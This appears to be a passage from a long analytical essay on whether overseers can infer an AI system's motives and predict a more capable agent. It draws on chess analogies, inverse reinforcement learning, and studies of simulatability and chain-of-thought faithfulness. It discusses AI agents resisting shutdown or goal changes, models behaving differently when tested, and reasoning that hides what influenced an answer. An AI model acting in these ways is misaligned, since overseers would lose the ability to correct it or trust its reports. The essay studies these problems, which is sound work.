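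Watching Alice play more hands would help reveal her motive. If she could see Bob's cards and knew that hers were better, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to have it. If she only called out of habit, she would also call when she knew she was losing. But these tests assume that Alice acts to get what she wants once she knows the facts. Without that assumption, she could want Bob to win but perversely always do what wins her the money, and so play every hand exactly like someone who wanted the money.

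Nobody would believe this description of Alice, but only because of what we already know about people. Her behaviour would give us no reason to reject it, however long we watched.

### What assumptions can do, and how wrong they can be

People can infer each other's goals, at least some of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this. They point out that people often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being irrational, and they take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. Being similar to the other person, which helped people in the experiments on reading thoughts, would be one way to have the right assumptions.

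An observer who makes suitable assumptions can infer a person's goal even from a failed attempt. For example, someone rattling a locked door clearly wants to get inside. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built on the assumption that agents have limited planning ability and replan as they go. It could infer goals from attempts that backtracked or never succeeded, more accurately than earlier methods of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

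Further assumptions can narrow the range of reward functions that would explain the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how to resolve the ambiguity when the agent's choices vary randomly in a particular, known way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the reward function can be recovered exactly if the observer already knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. In both cases, the observer needs knowledge about the planner or the rewards that the behaviour does not provide.

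The assumptions may have to be very accurate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when an observer's model of the planner is wrong. They score the inferred reward function by whether it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. An observer with exactly the right model of a noisy planner gets the ranking right, but they find that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. They expect every practical model of human behaviour to contain some error.

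This result shows that large errors are possible, but not that they are typical. It also matters more for some uses than others. An engineer who wants a car to drive like an expert needs only a reward function that makes the car drive well, even if it doesn't match what the expert cared about. But an overseer who wants to know an AI's motive needs the inferred reward function to match what the AI cares about.

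Wrong assumptions about what options an agent had are especially relevant to a system with strategies its overseers would not think of. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work which found that such assumptions can be catastrophic for inferring the agent's motive. Suppose a man takes the bus every day, and his neighbour thinks his only alternative is a long walk. The neighbour will conclude that he wants to save time. But if the man has a fast car in his garage, he can't be taking the bus to save time. If premise 3 is right, the overseers of a far more capable system will keep misjudging its options in the same way.

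### Evidence from inside, and prediction without a motive

If Alice explains why she called, her explanation is also behaviour, and an observer has to assume something about her honesty and self-knowledge to interpret it. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment were probably honest, but they did not know that the stockings' position had influenced their choice.

Looking at how Alice decides is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two short programs that both make her call in this hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice they were dealing with, provided the quantity labelled as Bob's behaviour really represented it. Researchers who audit AI models by examining their internals have the same advantage,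 but they also depend on their labels being correct.

Overseers could predict a system's actions without knowing its motive if they had its complete policy, because all the explanations that fit the policy predict the same actions. But they see only a sample of the system's behaviour and have to extend it to new situations. They may also change the planner. Suppose Alice takes lessons and becomes much better at judging hands. She will win more if she wants money, but start losing if she wants Bob to win. Developers who make an AI system more capable could be similarly surprised by its behaviour, even if its goals stayed the same.

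Knowing an AI's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI that has a known goal, pursues it as well as it can, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure.

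Only 40% of the earlier patients had good blood pressure to begin with, so the records do not show how the other 60% would respond if a drug improved theirs. The AI could hold at least two beliefs about this that fit the records. If it believes that B helps 80% of the new patients and A helps 20%, it will choose B. If it believes that A helps 80% and B helps 40%, it will choose A. Nobody could tell from its past decisions which of these it believes. The guest had the same problem when she knew that her host wanted to help, but not that he believed the trains were on strike.

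Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular decisions in a new setting. If those decisions are the dangerous ones, overseers have a useful guarantee without knowing what the AI will do. They are less likely to get one when similar circumstances were rare in the old setting.

### Inferring the goals of language models

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of their answers, and it is hard to tell what reward function such training has taught. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends using inverse reinforcement learning to examine these hidden objectives. The method has an extra weakness when applied to language models, because a model may be able to detect when someone is testing it.

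*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs that behaviour can identify a goal typically assume that the agent behaves optimally, that its behaviour follows a constant pattern, and that this pattern does not depend on how the observer collects the data. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, these assumptions no longer hold, and a limited number of tests may not be enough to identify its goal. Similarly, a driver who slows down whenever he sees a police car will look law-abiding to the police however far they follow him. This argument does not show that any particular model changes its behaviour when tested, but overseers who rely on tests have to rule that out by other means.

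Premise 2 is that people infer each other's motives accurately because they are similar and tell each other their motives, and that an AI may not be similar to us or tell us its motives. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the general idea, since it shows that nobody can infer a motive from behaviour without further assumptions. But the theorem also applies to people, so it cannot show that an AI's motives are harder to infer. That depends on whether the assumptions people make about each other also hold for the AI. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky suggests that many of them may hold for a language model trained on human writing, but Skalse and Abate's work indicates that nearly correct assumptions may not be accurate enough.

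The premise also omits some sources of assumptions. Developers know how they trained a model, and they can put it in the same situation thousands of times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with Alice. If the model does not behave differently when it detects a test, this gives them a far more complete record of its policy than anyone has of a person's.

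## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than oneself

Developers can't test a system in every situation it will meet, so overseers have to predict what it will do in the others. Vernor Vinge had the same difficulty when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius, but can't work out what someone far cleverer than the author would do next.

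### Where the argument is strict

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that, in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It uses the same argument as Yampolskiy's proof, with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, as the example. An amateur who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play at least as well by making those moves herself. Amateurs can't play that well, so they can't predict its move in every position.

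This reasoning holds strictly only for someone who must predict every move within the game's time limit and without a computer. Relaxing any of these conditions lets a weaker player predict a good deal.

Many chess moves are easy to predict because the player has hardly any choice. During the 2006 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik's opponents claimed that his moves matched a computer's suspiciously often. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of lecture slides, describes a check of the second game, in which 29 of Kramnik's last 32 moves matched the choices of the program Fritz 9. But 21 of the 32 moves were completely forced, and on another five, several moves were equally good. The remaining six included two clear mistakes. So a person can match an engine on more than 90% of moves without playing like one. Overseers who correctly predict most of what an AI system does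 may likewise be predicting only its routine actions, and their record is little evidence of how well they can predict the few decisions where its greater ability matters.

Extra time also helps people predict a more capable agent. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle, but it would take longer than a lifetime. More realistically, an amateur who studies one position for a month may find the move that a grandmaster plays in a minute. An overseer can have this extra time when a system proposes a plan and waits for approval, but not when it acts at once.

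Running a copy of a machine can predict its behavior perfectly. If Deep Blue always made the same move in the same position, anyone with a second copy could set up the position and see the move. Developers can run copies of an AI system too, but to learn what it will do next month they would also need to know what inputs it will receive then. A stronger program can't predict moves as reliably as a copy can. According to *Four Data Science Curveballs*, modern chess engines on ordinary computers are vastly stronger than any human player. Such an engine could beat a weaker program without predicting its moves, because the weaker program would sometimes choose moves that the engine rejects. As in Nagel's guessing game, being able to reason further doesn't reveal how far the other player has reasoned.

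Yampolskiy cites two results from computer science that seem to limit prediction even for someone who has the program. Rice's theorem implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some given way, though it still allows proofs about a particular program. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that nobody can find out what some programs will do except by running them. Both results apply even to programs with no intelligence, so neither is about intelligence. Large-scale behaviour can sometimes be predicted even when the details are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy also cites, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some automata whose details nobody can predict without running them, they built simpler ones that reproduce the large-scale behaviour.

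### Being surer of the result than of the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will achieve its goal. As an observer raises her estimate of a chess program's skill, she becomes less confident about its next move and more confident that it will win.

Chess ratings show how large the difference can be. Under the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of d points, the expected score is

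1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the gap is 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest on record. Against him at that level, a club player rated 2082 should expect about one point from a hundred games, for instance from two draws and 98 losses.

Suppose the club player also tries to guess Carlsen's moves, and has a 50% chance of getting each one right. In a 40-move game, his chance of guessing them all is (1/2)^40, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Even with a 90% chance on each move, he would guess them all in only about one game in 68. But he could confidently predict the result before the first move.

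Part of this contrast arises only because a long sequence is harder to predict than a summary of it. A commenter on the LessWrong rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that the same contrast holds for coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that about half of a large number of tosses will be heads, and this doesn't make the coin intelligent.

Unlike the total of a series of tosses, the winner of a chess game can't be predicted from the odds of each move alone. Arbital shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At every turn, an amateur gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about the next move of either program, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. Suppose that at each turn she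 gives a total probability of 5% to moves that would lose the game. RandomBlue would then make at least one such move in 87% of 40-move games (1 − 0.95^40), while Deep Blue would hardly ever make one. The amateur doesn't know which moves these are, or she would have given them no probability, but she does know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win.

Her reaction to a surprise therefore depends on which program she thinks she is playing. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should expect to lose sooner, because it has probably seen something she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she should be pleased. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post on this idea, noted that a player who moves at random also makes unpredictable moves but predictably loses. An overseer who sees an AI system do something odd has to decide whether the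 system has seen something the overseer missed or has made a mistake.

In the extreme case, the observer cannot predict systematic errors in the agent's estimates or think of a better way for it to get what it wants. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls such an agent efficient relative to that observer. It compares the agent's estimates to share prices, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. The observer can still predict a minimum for how well the agent will do. If her best plan would make a thousand paperclips, an efficient agent that wants paperclips will not knowingly choose one that makes nine hundred.

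A chess program is efficient relative to most people, but according to the entry, there is no known agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity outside very limited domains. A commenter there objected that few arguments about superintelligence need to assume such an agent, since they usually concern systems that are better than people in some ways and worse in others. People who know such a system's weaknesses can predict some of its mistakes, but its better strategies may still surprise them.

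### Options nobody thought of

An amateur who can't predict Deep Blue's move can still list every legal move. In many real situations, overseers can't list a system's options, a problem called cognitive uncontainability. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that the problem depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine every plan a strong chess program might follow on the board, but he knows that it won't knock the board over.

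*Rich domain* gives two conditions that make a domain hard to contain. The first is that people cannot search all the best strategies, because there are too many and they follow no simple pattern. The second is that people cannot easily use the known rules to show that a given result is impossible. The entry ranks domains by richness, from noughts and crosses as a logical game, through chess and Go, to noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole.

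Noughts and crosses appears twice because in a real game a player can also act on the opponent. In the abstract game, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that the proof of a draw covers only moves on the grid.

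In the strong form of uncontainability, a strategy depends on facts the overseers don't know. The 11th-century reader of an air conditioner's blueprint could have understood a scheme to cool his house with river water. His brain was much like a modern engineer's, but he didn't know the physics behind the air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability* uses a similar comparison to argue that people should expect to be surprised. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen what people in the 20th would be able to do, and people today have no special reason to think they know all the laws that matter.

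A system can also be unpredictable without being more capable overall. It may know something its overseers don't, or consider options they would not. A weak chess program that tries sacrifices no person would consider may surprise a master and still lose. Yudkowsky thinks most stories about AI programs doing surprising things involve systems of this kind. Overseers of such a system would be unsure of both its actions and the results, because they could not count on it to succeed as they could count on Deep Blue to win.

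Greater capability does not always lead to better strategies. Arbital describes problems with one good solution surrounded by equally useless ones, so a searcher cannot tell whether it is getting closer. Guessing a long random password is one example. A much more intelligent agent would be no better at guessing, but it might get the password from the person who knows it.

### What stays predictable

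People can predict some things about an agent without knowing how it thinks. In a simple closed game such as noughts and crosses, they already know the best play, so nobody can surprise them by playing better. Physical law rules out other results. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, because people understand the rules of chemistry and the physics behind them. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and suggested starting with what physics excludes. These predictions are reliable but leave a great deal open, since physics does not stop an AI system from deceiving its overseers.

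An observer may also recognise what something is for without knowing the final goal it serves. Arbital suggests that explorers who found a giant alien machine could guess that its metal pipes were meant to keep their shape and its superconducting cables to carry power, even if they had no idea what the power was for. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so an observer may be more confident about how an agent will act than about its final goal.

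Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, but that agents with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones. He called this instrumental convergence, and it allows some behaviour to be predicted without knowing an agent's final goal. An agent with a goal that extends into the future will usually be more likely to achieve it if the agent continues to exist and keeps that goal. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to resist changes to its goal, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom thought such predictions become more useful as intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise these reasons.

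Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goal so that others could trust its promises, or because the goal took up too much memory. Critics doubt that the tendency is strong. They argue that if an agent's desires were selected at random, its choices would be no more likely than not to promote its survival. Defenders reply that the critics' models leave out the kinds of action Bostrom had in mind. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and a system trained to finish long tasks is likely to have goals that it can better achieve by continuing to run. But its reason to survive may not override its other reasons. And overseers can use the prediction to anticipate what an agent will seek, but not how it will try to get it.

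Bostrom described two other ways to predict a superintelligent agent's motives. If its designers succeed in giving it a stable goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. If engineers make it by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warned that copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models might also inherit human motives, in a weaker way, if Christiano is right that they learn much of how to think by predicting people.

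Design can also give guarantees that do not depend on the agent's goal. A chess program that lists the legal moves and then picks one from the list will never move a rook diagonally, provided the list is correct. Its programmer can be sure of this without predicting how any game will go, because it holds for every move the program could choose. Arbital holds that anyone who approves a more capable successor will have to reason in this way, about all its possible actions at once. It is hard to find a property that covers every action and also rules out the harmful ones. Unlike legality in chess, "does not mislead its overseers" has no exact definition. The main research on such guarantees concerns agents much simpler than a trained language model, and Arbital describes it as slowly getting started.

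### Knowing the goal

To predict that a capable agent will succeed, an observer has to know what it is trying to achieve. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport can expect to catch her flight only if she believes he wants her to catch it. Her confidence in his driving is not evidence that he does.

Under the rules of chess, the goal is to win, but a player can lose on purpose. If there is a 20% chance that somebody has paid the stronger player to lose, and he always loses when he tries to, his expected score is 0.8 times the Elo forecast.

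| Rating gap | Expected score if he certainly wants to win | Expected score if there is a 20% chance he wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.727 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.792 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.799 |

However large the gap in skill, the forecast that the player will win never rises above 0.8. Evidence that he is even better than people thought would barely change it, but learning whether he took the bribe would settle whether he will win. His skill would also help him hide the bribe, because he could lose by making a mistake that good players sometimes make.

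The same limit applies to forecasts about a far more capable AI system. Evidence that it is good at getting what it wants cannot make people more confident of a good result than they are that it wants one. When no rule book defines the agent's goal, Arbital suggests looking for a short description of what its past actions have brought about, treating that as its goal, and expecting more of the same. This infers motive from behaviour, so it depends on assumptions that can't be derived from the behaviour itself. For example, a player who has won every game so far may be planning to lose on purpose when more money is bet on a match.

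### From chess to the world

The chess figures also depend on a record of past games, because ratings are valid only among players who have played one another or have opponents in common. Nobody has a comparable record for a new AI system in a kind of situation it has never faced. The 99% forecast for an 800-point gap therefore illustrates how certain an observer can be in a well-recorded game, but it is not an estimate of how often a more capable AI would outwit its overseers.

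In chess, one side's win is the other's loss, but in most of life one person's success can benefit another, as the airport passenger benefits from her driver's skill. Vingean reasoning lets us predict that a capable agent will get what it wants, but whether this harms anybody depends on what it wants. Skill also guarantees less in the world than in chess, because success may depend on luck or on other people. A backgammon champion can lose a game to a beginner because of the dice, and if Heninger and Johnson are right about chaos, some human behaviour may be as hard to predict as dice.

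This objection weakens the claim that a more capable system will reliably win, but it gives little reason to think overseers could predict the system's actions. An open world has more room than chess for strategies that overseers would not think of, including ones that fail. Overseers would then be less certain of the result than a chess spectator, and no better at predicting the moves.

A more capable agent may lack information. Arbital gives the example of a superintelligence that does not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. A person should still not expect it to guess 10% too high, because the agent could use any reasoning that revealed such an error to correct its estimate.

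That answer applies to reasoning the agent could repeat, but not to facts it has no access to. If an overseer plants a false password in a file and tells nobody, she may know that a system looking for passwords will be wrong about this one, however well it reasons. The Swedish police trainees had a similar advantage over suspects who did not know what evidence the police held. To use this advantage, the overseer has to guess that the system might want the password, but she doesn't have to predict its whole strategy. She also has to keep the secret from a system that may be able to read her notes or notice that the file looks like a trap.

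## Experiments on people predicting AI models

A chess forecast is based on thousands of earlier games. Researchers have begun to collect a similar record for language models by testing simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, with or without an explanation from the model.

In a typical test, a person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The person also makes predictions after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. If the explanation reveals what the answer depended on, the predictions should improve. Experimenters can check these predictions more reliably than inferences about human motives, because they can ask the model the changed question.

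### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave such a test to 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models in their work. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which the instructions called a robot. The researchers chose 50 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge and changed each in seven ways.

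One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The model answered no. The changed question was whether you could do it if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. Participants predicted whether the model would answer yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained in writing how they had decided. In the second phase they also saw the model's explanation for its first answer, which was that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, exist to honour actors, and would probably be damaged by bowling. The changed question removes only the objection about shape and weight, so a reader still has to guess whether the other objections would be enough for the model to answer no again.

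| How the researchers changed the question | Correct predictions without the explanation | Correct predictions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed something it assumed | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Made a word such as "all" or "some" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Added supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write a new question | 56% | 54% |
| Had GPT-4 write a new question | 46% | 47% |
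| Had Llama 3.3 write a new question | 58% | 58% |
| All seven | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People predicted the model's answers well when the change to the question was small, usually by assuming that the model would answer as before. They did worse than chance when the question reversed an assumption, possibly because the instructions had suggested that opposite conditions might lead to an opposite answer.

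With explanations, accuracy rose by only two percentage points, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Everyone made predictions without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the gain in accuracy. The couples who questioned each other in Eyal and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite pattern, but they could ask about the exact statements they had to predict, while the students could not ask the model anything.

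The students' notes suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the changed question. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

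This was a small study of a 2023 model. Tests of newer models have mostly used other models to make the predictions.

### Models as judges of other models

Hong and Roth also had two automated judges, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, predict the answers. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15.

Much of the gap between these gains and the students' two points comes from the scoring. The students had to choose an answer, but the automated judges could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as wrong. On one set of questions, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 36% to 66% when it saw the explanations, mainly because it attempted 77% of the questions instead of 44%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 81% to 85%. The judges were also poor substitutes for the students, since judge and student made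 the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) found a more basic problem. Its judges had to predict the output of classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. The classifier had got half of the test examples wrong, so a judge that always gave the correct occupation would score 50%. On several sets of texts, judges scored above 70% knowing only the task and the names of the categories, without seeing any explanation or any of the classifier's other answers. A judge that scores 70% must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

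Explanations then changed few of the judges' predictions. For one group of biographies, covering dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's dentist category with terms such as "teeth", while another gave academic terms such as "Professor" as evidence against the person being a dentist. The main judge averaged 71% with either method's explanations.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly do the classification themselves and pay little attention to the explanations, but they tested this hypothesis only on fairly small models that did not reason step by step. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The researchers also replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that judges could not simply solve the task themselves. The best explanation was then one that revealed the hidden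 name but nothing about how the classifier worked.

Cronbach made the same criticism of Dymond's test of empathy, in which people could score well without understanding the person they were judging. An automated judge may predict a model accurately only because it knows the subject or makes the same mistakes as the model. Comparing its scores with and without explanations, as Hong and Roth did, corrects for most of this. But if the difference is small, the comparison can't show whether the explanation was useless or the judge ignored it. Studies that rely on automated judges therefore provide little evidence about what a human overseer would learn from the same explanations, particularly when the judge resembles the model more than the overseer does.

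### Judging a model's skills by human standards

People who have no explanation can still use a model's record to predict what it will do, but they may read that record as they would a person's. Language models that handled dozens of languages have miscounted the letters in a word, whereas a colleague who can translate a contract from Chinese can almost certainly count them.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether language models perform the way people expect, and tried to measure how people generalise from one performance to another. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, cite earlier research showing that people who see an example of a model's work often can't use it to predict how the model will do on a different task. They also cite two studies in which people thought a system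 was less accurate if it had failed at easy tasks than if it had failed at hard ones. That would be a sensible judgement about a student, because someone who can't do easy problems probably can't do hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues tested whether the number of failures people see from an AI tool, and the difficulty of the tasks it fails on, affect how much they will pay to use it. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. The average bid was 23 cents when the tool had failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents when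 it had failed on complex ones, but this difference was not significant.

The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more. Those failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI more, but they did not clearly have the same effect on bids, possibly because the pattern of failures was easy to see. People rely on calculators that can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation, because they know what to expect. If so, people can learn to predict a system that doesn't behave like a human, provided its failures follow a pattern they can notice.

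People may be slow to learn how accurate an AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with the same AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between the tasks. Within a task, people revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. For instance, if the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, they would typically lower it to around 70%.

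People also carried over part of their estimate of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh each time. That standard seems too strict, because a system that does well at one task may well be better than average at others. Carrying over part of the estimate is a mistake only if the skills are less closely related than the user assumes.

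In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance which of the AI's answers would be wrong. The results therefore show how people respond to a record of right and wrong answers, but not how accurately they would predict a real model.

Teaching people how a system works does not necessarily make them better at supervising it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. But the study was small, and in a pilot with eight people, the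 group who knew less accepted more of the faulty suggestions.

### Whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like the model's account of its reasons, and an overseer could use it to catch a bad decision before the model acts. But people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, even for choosing a pair of stockings, so a model's account also needs checking.

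To check whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask again with an extra sentence at the start, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that reasoning models can use a hint without acknowledging it.

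*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to models from several developers and found that they acknowledged hints at very different rates. The overall rate also depended on how responses were classified. One automated method classed 69.7% of the cases as faithful, and another classed 82.6%. For hints that invited a model to agree with somebody, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Rates from studies that used different methods are therefore hard to compare, and a higher rate for a newer model may reflect only a more lenient classifier.

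Models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers to users, so an overseer who sees only the final answer will miss some influences that the reasoning mentions. This matters for monitorability, which is how easily someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Models in every family were less likely to acknowledge hints involving social pressure than hints involving breaking a rule.

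*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Malle's distinction between an agent's reasons and the causal history of those reasons shows how. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model consider answer C, and it then finds an argument for C that convinces it. The argument is the model's reason, and the hint is part of the background. A chain of thought that gives only the argument is incomplete but not false. A model may also mention the hint only when checking its finished answer, even if the hint played no part in reaching it.

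For an overseer, though, an incomplete account can be as bad as a false one. A model might recommend a supplier because of an instruction in an email, then justify the choice by listing the supplier's real merits. An overseer who doesn't know about the email cannot predict that the model will recommend another supplier if a different email contains that instruction.

Hint tests are also becoming less informative. They work only if a model follows the hint, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that this is increasingly uncommon. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. Results from hint tests may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that improved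 results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 on general benchmark questions.

### Explanations that help without being true

Mayne and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness by prediction. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models predicted the answers for similar cases that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve:

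(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The researchers got similar results using chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

The predictors in this study were also models, so the suspicion that automated judges bypass explanations applies to them too. That can't account for the whole result, because they predicted better when they saw the explanations. But an explanation could help by showing how any competent model would approach such a case, without revealing anything about the model that wrote it.

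Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

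A model's own explanation was consistently better than the substitutes written by other models, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes gave about nine tenths of the benefit, even though those other models had no access to how the original model had decided. Similarly, the outsiders in the job-application experiment matched the readers without having access to how the readers had decided.

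An explanation can improve prediction without stating the true cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes these two qualities from each other and from plausibility. Suppose a model bases its diagnoses on blood pressure but explains them by age. Older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so a doctor who believes the explanation will predict most of the diagnoses correctly. She will be wrong about a young patient with high blood pressure, and she could not have foreseen this from her earlier successful predictions.

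Mayne and colleagues found failures of this kind. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the changed case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The women survived both times, which the stated principle does not explain. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

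Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. This is discouraging because overseers want explanations mainly to learn what a model values. These models also had no clear incentive to mislead, so the results may not hold for a model trained not to confess.

Overseers who can run a model may not need its explanation of its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a short program with the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in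 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

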